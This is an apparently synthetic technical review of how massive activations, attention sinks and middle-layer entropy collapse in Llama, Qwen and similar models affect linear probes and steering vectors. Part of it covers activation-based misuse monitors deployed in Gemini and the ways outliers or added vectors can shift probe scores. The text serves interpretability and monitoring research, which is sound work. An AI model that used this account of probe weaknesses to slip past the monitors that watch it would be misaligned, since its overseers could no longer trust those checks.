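# How outlier activations and compressed middle layers affect steering and probing in language models

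## Steering, probing and the two anomalies

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text by passing the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every piece. Probing means training a small classifier on these numbers, for instance to detect malicious requests. Steering means adding other numbers to them while the model runs, to change its behavior. Both often use the middle layers, which have two anomalies in many models. A handful of the numbers there are thousands of times larger than the rest, and by one common measure the numbers for a whole prompt collapse to almost a single dimension.

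A monitor is a probe with a fixed alarm threshold that flags inputs or outputs in a deployed product. Google DeepMind has deployed such probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to catch misuse such as requests for help with cyberattacks, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work behind them in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it is increasingly urgent to deploy monitors that inspect internal activations, because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.

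### Inside a Transformer

Nearly all current language models are Transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a table assigns each token a vector, which in LLaMA2-7B, a model from Meta that recurs throughout this literature, has 4,096 entries. An entry of such a vector, at any layer, is an activation. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers, and each consists of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately. Neither block replaces the vector $h$ that comes in. The block computes an output and adds it:

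$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h))$$

Here $F$ stands for the block, and the running total is the token's residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, a huge value that an early block adds stays until a later block adds its negative. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the largest values in Llama and Qwen models appear and disappear this way.

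RMSNorm, the step before each block, rescales the vector:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries and $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of $h$. The output always has length $\sqrt{d}$, so RMSNorm keeps the direction of the vector and discards its length. (Real models also multiply each entry by a learned constant, which the formula omits because the next weight matrix can absorb it.)

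When a vector has one very large entry, RMSNorm shrinks all the others. A vector of 4,096 entries, all of size 1, has length 64, which is $\sqrt{d}$, so RMSNorm leaves it unchanged. If one entry grows to 1,000, the length becomes about 1,002, and RMSNorm scales the large entry to about 64 and each of the others to about 0.06. The small entries keep their proportions to one another, but the next block receives them at roughly a sixteenth of their former size.

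Attention uses many parallel units called heads. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the normalized vector. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and a softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values. Because the weights sum to one, a head must put weight on some tokens even when no earlier token is relevant. In practice, many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the prompt, regardless of its meaning. A token that receives attention in this way is called an attention sink.

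To measure how common attention sinks are, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads in each layer that give the first token at least 0.3 of their attention on average. They report in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that nearly all heads met this threshold in the middle layers of several models. Most of that attention has little direct effect on the output. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* that the value vectors of sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B are comparatively small, so a head that attends to a sink adds little to the residual stream.

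### Steering vectors and probes

Steering replaces the residual stream at some point in the run with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A popular way to get $v$ is the difference in means: the average activation on examples with a property, minus the average on examples without it. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built theirs from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a trait such as sycophancy and the other does not. They recorded the residual stream at the answer token, once for each answer, and averaged the differences over the dataset. To steer, they added between −1.5 and 1.5 times the result at the last token of a new prompt and measured how the gap between the model's scores for the two answers moved.

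A linear probe turns the same residual stream into a single number,

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where $w$ is a direction and $b$ a constant, and a high $s$ means that the property is probably present. Kramár and colleagues find $w$ and $b$ by gradient descent on labelled prompts. In the simplest of their probes they average the score over all tokens of the prompt, squash the result to a number between 0 and 1, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold $\tau$. They choose the threshold in advance, on validation data. This matters for everything that might disturb activations, since a shift that moves all scores up by the same amount leaves the ranking of prompts intact and still sets off false alarms. Disturbances of some kind are common in practice: the same researchers found that probes trained on short prompts generalize badly to long ones.

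A difference in means can serve as a probe too. Write $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the two averages and set

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot (\mu_+ + \mu_-)$$

Then $s$ is positive exactly when $h$ lies closer to $\mu_+$ than to $\mu_-$. So one vector can be used for both probing and steering, but success at one is weak evidence about the other. Adding $\alpha w$ to $h$ raises the probe's score by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$ whether or not the model's behaviour changes.

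Steering requires choosing a layer, a token position and a strength, while probing requires only a layer and a position. The same steering strength can have very different effects at different layers and positions. When a steering vector $v$ is added to an activation $h$ with strength $\alpha$, the next block's computation depends only on the direction of $h + \alpha v$. The same $\alpha v$ can therefore turn a short $h$ a long way but barely turn a very long one.

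Researchers usually choose the steering layer by trying every layer. Tan and colleagues did this on validation data and found that the best layer was much the same across datasets, so they used layer 13 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Even at those layers, the effect of steering varied widely from input to input across 40 datasets, and in several datasets it was the opposite of the intended effect for almost half of the inputs. Part of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, although the researchers had balanced the labels in the training data. Huge activations aren't needed to explain that bias, so when a steering vector fails in a layer with outliers, the outliers are not necessarily the cause.

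### Two kinds of outlier

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the largest values "massive activations". They loosely define these as activations that exceed 100 in magnitude and are at least around 1,000 times the median of their hidden state, the matrix of all token vectors at one layer. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four such values among roughly 40,000, with magnitudes of about 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477 against a median of 0.2. All of them were in dimensions 1415 and 2533, on the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30. In LLaMA2-13B they appeared only on the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also appeared on words such as "and" and "of".

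When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on a set of standard question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting each activation to its average over many texts instead left accuracy unchanged. The researchers describe the activations as fixed biases because the model evidently depends on their presence but hardly on their variation.

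An outlier dimension, unlike a massive activation, is a coordinate whose values are unusually large or variable across many tokens. Dettmers and colleagues used a criterion for these dimensions in 2022 that Sun, Chen and colleagues later applied to the Llama models. A dimension counts if its magnitude exceeds 6.0 in more than a quarter of the layers and on more than 6% of the tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. By this test, LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier dimensions and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them has massive activations. Other definitions separate the two less cleanly. Ranking dimensions by variance, for example, can mix them, because a single value of 2,000 on the first token can push its dimension to the top of the list.

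Papers often confuse massive activations, which occur on only a few tokens, with dimensions that are large on every token. An and colleagues use the term "activation outliers" for values more than 1,000 times the average magnitude, which in LLaMA2-7B occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533. They credit Dettmers and colleagues with discovering activation outliers, but Dettmers and colleagues' criterion excludes those two dimensions. The distinction matters for steering and probing because it determines which remedy can work. Leaving the first token out of an average removes every massive activation in a model like LLaMA2-13B. In LLaMA2-7B it usually removes only two of the four, because the other two occur at the first full stop or line break. It doesn't fix a dimension that is large on every token in either model.

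It also changes how worrying a given site looks. Tan and colleagues steered Llama-2-7b-Chat at layer 13, well inside the range of layers where massive activations persist. But they took their vectors from the answer token and added them at the last token, and neither position would normally carry a massive activation in this model. Outlier dimensions are present at both positions.

Researchers described the many-token kind first, in 2021, as outlier dimensions in BERT and GPT-2, two early Transformer language models. According to An and colleagues, work that year by Kovaleva and colleagues and by Puccetti and colleagues found that removing outliers can badly damage a model. Dettmers and colleagues began studying outliers through their work on quantization, which means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits, such as 8 (the INT8 format) or 4 (NF4), to save memory and time. The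 simplest INT8 scheme divides the range from the largest negative to the largest positive value into about 255 equal steps. If the largest value is 2,622, each step is more than 20 wide, so an ordinary activation of 0.2 rounds to zero. Researchers named massive activations in 2024. A year later, Skean and colleagues reported the second anomaly, which concerns whole layers.

### One prompt or many prompts

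The second anomaly is the compression valley. Stack the vectors of all $T$ tokens of one prompt at some layer into a matrix $X$ with $T$ rows. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the matrix entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

The entropy is about 6.6 bits if the matrix spreads evenly over 100 directions, but only about 0.02 bits if one direction holds 99.9% of the total and the other 99 share the rest. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that, in the models they measured, entropy dropped below 0.5 bits at the layer where the length of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and recovered only late in the network. They place the compressed layers between roughly 20% and 85% of the model's depth. They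 also prove that a single row, if it is long enough, forces the entropy down whatever the other rows contain.

That result is about the tokens of a single prompt. Probes and steering vectors are computed from a different matrix, which has one row for each prompt. Each row might be the vector at the last token or an average over the tokens, and the matrix might cover a thousand prompts with the property and a thousand without. Researchers often describe these rows by their intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions they vary in. The two matrices can differ considerably at the same layer. Suppose the first token's vector is enormous and identical in every prompt, while the last token's vector is of ordinary size and depends on what the prompt says. Each prompt's matrix of token vectors will then have almost no entropy, but the matrix of last-token vectors, which leaves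 out the enormous row, may vary in hundreds of directions.

An average over tokens includes the huge vector unless researchers remove it. The vector would cancel in a difference in means if it were constant, but it is only nearly constant. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141 across texts, according to Sun, Chen and colleagues. That standard deviation is several hundred times the size of a typical activation.

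Embedding tasks use a model's internal vector as a summary of a text, for purposes such as search or classification. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues point out that these tasks tend to go best with vectors from the compressed middle layers, which suggests that low entropy does not mean lost information.

The two anomalies could make the middle layers worse for steering and probing, better, or only harder to measure. The layers would be worse if huge values swamped the direction that a probe or steering vector depends on, and better if compression removed variation unrelated to the property of interest. If the low entropy comes from a token that the probe never uses, the standard measures of geometry would look abnormal but the probe would work as before. A plot of entropy against depth looks the same in all three cases. Telling them apart requires removing the large values, or the tokens that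 carry them, and checking whether the probe's accuracy or the effect of steering changes along with the geometry.

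## How Llama and Qwen create and remove massive activations

In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined, one or two blocks near the start of the network add the massive activations to the residual stream, and a few blocks near the end add their negatives. The researchers found these blocks by looking at each block's own output separately from the stream's running total. They number blocks instead of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, so attention blocks have odd numbers and feed-forward blocks have even numbers.

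| Model | Blocks | Blocks that write the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 (layer 2) | 62 (layer 31) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8 and 10 (layers 4 and 5) | 54 and 55 (layers 27 and 28) |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 (layer 7) | 70 and 72 (layers 35 and 36) |

The researchers call the early blocks step-up blocks and the late ones step-down blocks. The blocks in between also add to the same dimensions, but the amounts are typically two or three orders of magnitude smaller than the existing values, so those values stay almost constant through the middle of the network.

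### A feed-forward block that squares its input

Nearly all of the blocks in the table are feed-forward blocks. In Llama and Qwen these have a design called SwiGLU:

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the normalized vector of one token. The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each map it to a vector about three times as long. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies these two vectors entry by entry, and $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones to nearly zero.

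For the tokens that are about to receive massive activations, SiLU turns out to change very little in these blocks. Without it, every output entry is a sum of products of two linear functions of $x$, which makes it a quadratic form:

$$F(x)_k \approx x^\top S_k\, x$$

The symmetric matrix $S_k$ depends only on the weights, and there is one for each dimension $k$ of the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, the matrices for the dimensions with massive activations have a single eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ that is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretching.) If $s$ is the matching eigenvector, with length 1, then

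$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$. The last step uses the fact that RMSNorm gives $x$ the length $\sqrt{d}$.

For a vector that points in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. For a vector perfectly aligned with $s$, the output is $d\lambda_k$, which is 4,096 times as large in LLaMA2-7B. Even a vector 60 degrees away from $s$ produces an output 1,024 times as large. One block can therefore amplify the activations of a few tokens by a factor of a thousand without amplifying the others.

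The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all the affected dimensions. A token that triggers a massive activation in one of them therefore triggers one in all of them, and the ratio of the activation in dimension $k$ to that in dimension $l$ is $\lambda_k/\lambda_l$ for every such token. The four values in LLaMA2-7B from the previous section fit this pattern, since 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547 and 802 is 1.68 times 477.

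The $S_k$ matrices come from the weights alone, so researchers can find the affected dimensions without running the model. In Llama 3 8B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found unusually large matrices at dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062, the same dimensions that hold the massive activations. These dimensions have to be found again for each model, even for a retrained copy of the same one. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410M, a small open model, that differed only in their random seed. The three largest dimensions on the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. Within a run, the largest dimensions settle early, by about step 4,000 of 143,000 in the default run, and they did not change across ten unrelated passages of text.

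SwiGLU makes this amplification efficient, but massive activations also form without SwiGLU. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with other feed-forward designs and found that the largest activation was 3,369 with the older GeLU design, compared with 3,818 with SwiGLU. It still reached 688 when they replaced each feed-forward block with a single linear layer, and 637 when they replaced it with more attention, though in both cases it built up gradually over several layers.

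### Which tokens set it off

The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block only multiplies its normalized vector by a matrix that is the same in every prompt. In the early layers, this transformation turns almost any token towards $s$. To check this, the researchers put every item of each model's vocabulary in first position. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 items produced massive activations there, and in each of the other six models over 98% did. The same items rarely did so later in a text. The few exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data.

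Full stops and line breaks develop massive activations in a similar way. Their embeddings align with the learned constants in RMSNorm, so its output for them is unusually large, and many early heads then attend from such a token mostly to itself. This puts the token in nearly the same situation as a first token, and the same fixed transformations move it towards $s$.

### What later blocks receive

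Suppose that after the step-up block a token's vector has the values 2,000 and 1,000 in two dimensions and values of about 0.2 in the other 4,094. RMSNorm turns these into roughly 57, 29 and 0.006. The small entries together make up only about 0.003% of the vector's squared length. If another affected token has different small entries but its two large ones are also in the ratio 2 to 1, the next block receives practically the same vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this in LLaMA2-7B, where the affected tokens' vectors point in various directions before the step-up block and in almost identical directions after it, with cosine similarities close to 1.

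A near-constant vector makes it easy to build an attention sink. It makes the first token's key nearly the same in every prompt, and in practice that key is confined to one or two dimensions of the head's space. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other tokens, so the first token gets the highest score by default.

Qwen3-4B provides a stricter test of how constant the vector is. Many models put the same special start token before every prompt, so it is no surprise that their first-token vector never changes. Qwen3-4B doesn't, so its first token varies with the prompt. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it questions, mathematics, logic puzzles and text to continue, ranging from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. The massive activation always appeared at layer 7. From that layer on, the first token's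 vector had almost the same direction for every input, and its length stayed nearly the same through the middle layers.

Shi and colleagues call the layer where this happens the massive emergence layer. It is layer 7 in Qwen3-8B too, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 2 in Mistral-7B, and the two Qwen figures agree with the block numbers above. The layer's feed-forward block is the main source of the massive activations, though perhaps not the only one. When they removed this block, the first token still developed large values in the middle layers, but these faded in the deeper ones. They also report, but do not explain, massive activations in the last two layers of the network. The step-down blocks may produce these, since a block has to write a value as large as the one it cancels.

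### Loosening the first token

Shi and colleagues suspected that such a rigid first token makes attention less responsive to the input, so they built WeMask to make the token less rigid. Just before attention, WeMask zeroes the entries of the first token's vector in the dimensions where the learned RMSNorm constants are largest. The researchers tested it on a Qwen3-4B they had fine-tuned on instructions. Masking 10% of the dimensions, without further training, raised the model's average over five benchmarks from 64.43 to 64.91.

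That gain is very small. The researchers compared several masking rates on the same benchmarks, which favours the method a little. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all five scores fell slightly. WeMask had a larger effect on XSTest, which measures whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. The score rose from 66.2 to 73.8 with half of the dimensions masked. There is therefore little reason to use WeMask for general accuracy, and its effect on refusals would need to be replicated in other models.

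Masking the dimensions with the largest activations, instead of the largest constants, reduced accuracy from 80.3% to 49.2% on PIQA and from 86.7% to 29.1% on ARC-C. Both results are close to guessing, since PIQA questions have two options and ARC-C questions usually have four. Completely masking the first token's attention input in the finished model was similarly destructive, with an average score of 37.89. Fine-tuning with this mask in place raised the average to 62.24, only about two points below normal fine-tuning, so the model can learn to perform almost as well without that input.

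### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

In a trained model, attention sinks depend on massive activations. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's feed-forward output to the first token in Llama 3 8B, no sinks formed in any layer. The entropy drop, covered in the next section, also disappeared. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that clamping three dimensions to zero or to their median cut attention on the first token from 0.675 to 0.049, but that this causal link depends on the architecture.

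Experiments that trained models from scratch led to a different conclusion. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one thing at a time. They measured perplexity (how badly the model predicts text), the largest activation, and the sink ratio, which is the share of all attention heads that give, on average, more than 0.3 of their attention to some position in the first half of a text.

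| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalize each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalize inputs only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace RMSNorm with DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Compute the loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
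| Add a gate to each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

Normalizing each block's output limits how much a block can add to the residual stream, so values in the thousands can't build up, but the sinks stay. DynamicTanh squashes each entry separately, so a large entry can no longer shrink the others, but the model still makes the first token a sink by some other means. Training only on later positions removes most of the sinks but makes the largest activation ten times larger. Perplexity hardly changes in any of these runs, so a model of this kind can predict text well without massive activations or sinks.

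Small differences in the sink ratio probably mean nothing. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the share of attention going to the sink ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% in small models that differed only in random seed. Those models had trained for only 1,500 steps, and larger runs may vary less. But the fall from 46% to 6% with a gate is hard to attribute to chance, because gates that could not respond to the current token left the ratio above 30%.

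DynamicTanh did much worse in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A 2-billion-parameter model using it diverged at the usual learning rate. At the only rate where it trained, its final loss was 2.216, against 1.964 for the standard model, which means its perplexity was almost 30% higher. One difference is that the standard model's learning rate was about 14 times as high as the one Sun, Canziani and colleagues used. DynamicTanh may therefore be adequate at low learning rates and fail at high ones, but nobody has compared the two set-ups directly.

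Qiu and colleagues also clipped every activation above a limit during training. With a limit of 100 or less, training diverged. After they added gates to the attention heads, a limit of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. This fits the other training runs reasonably well. Models can do without massive activations if the architecture gives them another way to do the same job, but they do badly if the large values are removed without a replacement.

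### What the sink is for

The most common explanation for sinks is that their small value vectors let a head do nothing when it has nothing useful to add. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token, whose value vector is the smallest in the text. The gate results support this explanation, since a gate that responds to the current token gives each head a direct way to switch off. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) also proves that softmax attention needs a sink for a task in which a head must act on a trigger and otherwise do nothing. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, can solve the same task without a sink.

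Barbero and colleagues add a reason why it is useful for an attention head to do nothing. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and in a deep network with long inputs, repeated mixing would make the tokens' vectors more and more alike. Attention to the first token reduces this mixing. They tested this in Gemma 7B by changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they had removed the start token. If this account is right, larger models should need more sinks. In Llama 3.1, with a stricter threshold of 0.8, the share of heads with sinks does rise with model size, from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

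Under this account, longer training contexts should also produce more sinks, but the evidence conflicts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks with a context of 128 tokens and many with 2,048. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a sink ratio of 42% with a context of 256 tokens and 46% with 4,096, and sinks only became rare when they excluded early positions from the loss. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. Their models were about 60 times larger than Barbero's and were trained on 20 times as much text, so sinks may need more training to form when contexts are short. In both accounts, a sink reduces what a token takes in from the rest of the text.

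In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in image models. In the first kind, the sink's value vector is close to zero, so the head does almost nothing. In the second, the value vector is of ordinary size, and the head copies the same information to every token. It is unclear whether the second kind matters in language models.

None of this explains why the activations are so large, since later blocks receive only the normalized vector, which would be nearly the same for a value of 500 as for one of 2,500. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) proposes an explanation based on training. Training computes a gradient for each activation, which measures how the loss would change if the activation changed. Gradients flow backwards along the attention weights, so when hundreds of later tokens attend to the first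 one, their gradients accumulate there. RMSNorm divides the gradient passing back through it by roughly the length of the vector, so a very long vector limits this accumulation.

If so, weakening the gradients in some other way should shrink the massive activations and leave the sinks. Chen and colleagues added a function that weakens the gradients reaching small value vectors. One version changed only the gradients, not how the model's outputs were calculated. In a model of 0.3 billion parameters, the massive activations shrank substantially and strong sinks remained, so the drop must come from the altered gradients. The amount of weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, also affects the size of the massive activations. Without it, the largest activation in the 7-billion-parameter runs rose from 3,818 to 12,275, while sinks did not increase and perplexity got slightly worse.

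### Choosing a token and a layer

The affected tokens are poor places for a probe. The first token can't attend to the rest of the prompt, so its vector contains nothing about a malicious request that comes later, with or without massive activations. A full stop or line break comes after other text, so its vector might summarize that text. The vector's small entries are still in the residual stream after the step-up block, where a probe could in principle read them, but the geometry of RMSNorm implies that later blocks receive them at a tiny fraction of their usual size. None of the experiments above trained a probe on such a token.

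The same geometry makes steering work poorly at the affected tokens. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 20 to one of length 2,236, as in the example above, rotates the longer vector by only about half a degree.

Choosing a different layer does little to avoid the problem, because nearly every middle layer lies between the step-up and step-down blocks. Leaving out the affected tokens is easier. The boundaries matter more for comparisons between layers. Between layers 6 and 7 of Qwen3-8B, any statistic that includes the first token will jump, even if the other tokens' activations haven't changed.

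Published layer numbers need checking. Shi and colleagues place the emergence layer at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 in its instruction-tuned version, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented massive activations in the closely related Llama 3 8B by intervening at the first layer. Shi and colleagues note that the first token's vector keeps growing after the emergence layer in Llama 3.1, so the two groups may have picked different points in the same period of growth. Plotting the length of the first token's vector at each layer for a few prompts shows where this growth occurs in a given model.

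Researchers should also keep the start token when they collect activations, if the model always had one during training. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the start token fixed in first position and then removed it. The share of sink heads fell from 91% to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so activations recorded without the token come from a model that barely works. Models trained without a fixed start token used whichever token came first as the sink.

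Some newer models have no massive activations. Qiu and colleagues found none in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model with a learned sink built into its attention, or in Qwen3-Next, whose attention has gates. The largest value in Qwen3-Next's residual stream was 38.5. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still draw substantial attention despite the model's built-in sink. Both GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next still have outlier dimensions. In Qwen3-Next, dimension 1572 is consistently larger than all others across tokens. The older Qwen3-235B has both kinds of outlier in a single dimension, 1423, which exceeds 1,000 on the first token and is also unusually large on most of the others.

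## Why one huge token makes the middle layers look low-rank

Researchers first took the fall in matrix entropy as a sign that models discard information halfway through. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) computed the entropy of each prompt's token vectors at every layer. The entropy dropped in the middle of Pythia, a family of open Transformers, but stayed fairly flat in Mamba, which processes text without attention. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found that the dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and grew during training. An image model that predicts one patch after another had a comparable dip, but BERT, which reads a text in both directions, did not. The paper concluded that predicting the next item from earlier ones creates an information bottleneck in the middle layers.

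Massive activations are a simpler explanation. If one token's vector is long enough, the entropy has to be low, even if all the other tokens' vectors are as varied as possible.

### A bound on the entropy

Matrix entropy depends only on the shares $p_j$, where each share is a squared singular value $\sigma_j^2$ divided by the sum of them all. This sum equals the sum of the squared lengths of the rows of $X$, which has one row per token, so a token whose row is 100 times as long as the others adds as much to this sum as 10,000 of them. Skean and colleagues used plain dot products between token vectors, which don't correct for differences in length.

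Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues turned the observation into a theorem. Let $x_0$ be the first token's vector, let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_0$ and another token's vector $x_i$, and define

$$M = \lVert x_0 \rVert^2, \qquad R = \sum_{i \geq 1} \lVert x_i \rVert^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{i \geq 1} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

Here $M$ is the first token's squared length, and $R$ is the total for all the others. The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. The theorem is

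$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R$$

For the proof, recall that $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest value that $\lVert Xv \rVert^2$ takes over all vectors $v$ of length 1. Choosing $v = x_0 / \lVert x_0 \rVert$ gives

$$\sigma_1^2 \geq \sum_i \frac{(x_i \cdot x_0)^2}{\lVert x_0 \rVert^2} = M + \sum_{i \geq 1} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i = M + \alpha R$$

Since all the squared singular values add up to $M + R$, a bound on the top direction's share follows at once. With $c = M/R$,

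$$p_1 \geq p = \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}, \qquad \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_{j \geq 2} \sigma_j^2} \geq \frac{c + \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

The entropy is highest when the remaining share spreads evenly over the other $r - 1$ directions, where $r$ is the rank of $X$. This gives

$$H(X) \leq p \log\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log\frac{r-1}{1-p}$$

provided that $p$ is at least $1/r$, as it is whenever one token dominates. As the first token grows, $p$ approaches 1 and the bound approaches zero.

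### One hundred perpendicular tokens

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular to one another. The first has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 10. Then $M$ is 1,000,000, $R$ is 9,900 and $\alpha$ is 0, so the top direction holds 1,000,000/1,009,900, or 99.0%, of the total squared length. The bound on the entropy is about 0.10 nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

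Without the first token, the entropy is $\ln 99$, or about 4.6 nats. The other 99 vectors are the same in both calculations, so the first token alone causes the entropy to collapse.

Exponentiating the entropy gives an effective rank, $e^H$, which is roughly the number of directions the matrix uses. The table shows the effective rank under three ways of preparing the data.

| Treatment of the 100 vectors | Share of the top direction | Entropy (nats) | Effective rank |
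|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Subtract the average vector from each | 99.0% | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Scale each to the same length | 1.0% | 4.61 | 100 |
| Leave out the first token | 1.0% | 4.60 | 99 |

Centring, or subtracting the average, is a standard first step in this kind of analysis but does not help here, because the average contains only a hundredth of the huge vector. It shortens the first token's vector from 1,000 to about 990 and gives every other token a component of length 10 in the opposite direction.

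Centring does help if the entropy is low because the token vectors, though similar in length, share a large common component ($\alpha$ near 1). Subtracting the average would then raise the entropy, while leaving out the first token would change very little. We can therefore distinguish this cause from a single huge token by trying both treatments.

The small amount of entropy left in a collapsed layer depends heavily on the number of ordinary tokens and the length of their vectors. In the example, increasing the number of tokens from 100 to 1,000 raises the entropy from 0.10 to 0.93 nats. Many papers divide the entropy by its largest possible value to make prompts of different lengths comparable, but this still leaves a sixfold difference.

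Comparing entropy across prompts or models is therefore risky. Across the subjects of MMLU, a broad exam for language models, Skean and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama 3 8B was more accurate where its middle-layer entropy was lower, with a correlation of −0.43. They suggested that better compression helps the model focus, but the subjects may also differ in prompt length. In 2025, Skean and colleagues found higher entropy in Qwen 2.5-Math than in the ordinary Qwen 2.5, and concluded that fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning preserves more context. A shorter first-token vector in the mathematics model would also raise its entropy.

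The huge token also helps explain another of their results. They measured entropy at several points inside each layer and found that it dropped sharply in the residual stream but only mildly in the blocks' own outputs. If one early block writes a huge value and the stream carries it forward, the stream will have low entropy in every later layer, even though most blocks add nothing unusual. They proposed instead that residual connections filter out noise.

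In 2024, researchers found that the entropies of different prompts formed two separate clusters in some middle layers, most clearly for a set of medical questions. The split remains unexplained, and the researchers found no link to prompt length, difficulty or overlap with training data. An obvious next check would be to compare the lengths of the longest token vectors in the two clusters.

### Six models and an ablation

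Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested their account on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The models were Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. For each model, they correlated the change in the first token's length from one layer to the next with the change in entropy. The average correlation was −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. The change in length correlated less strongly with the change in attention sinks one layer later, at 0.58 ± 0.25. Llama 3 8B is an outlier in these figures because its first token is huge in almost every layer, which leaves little change to correlate. The layer-by-layer pattern was much the same for code, web text and harder mathematics.

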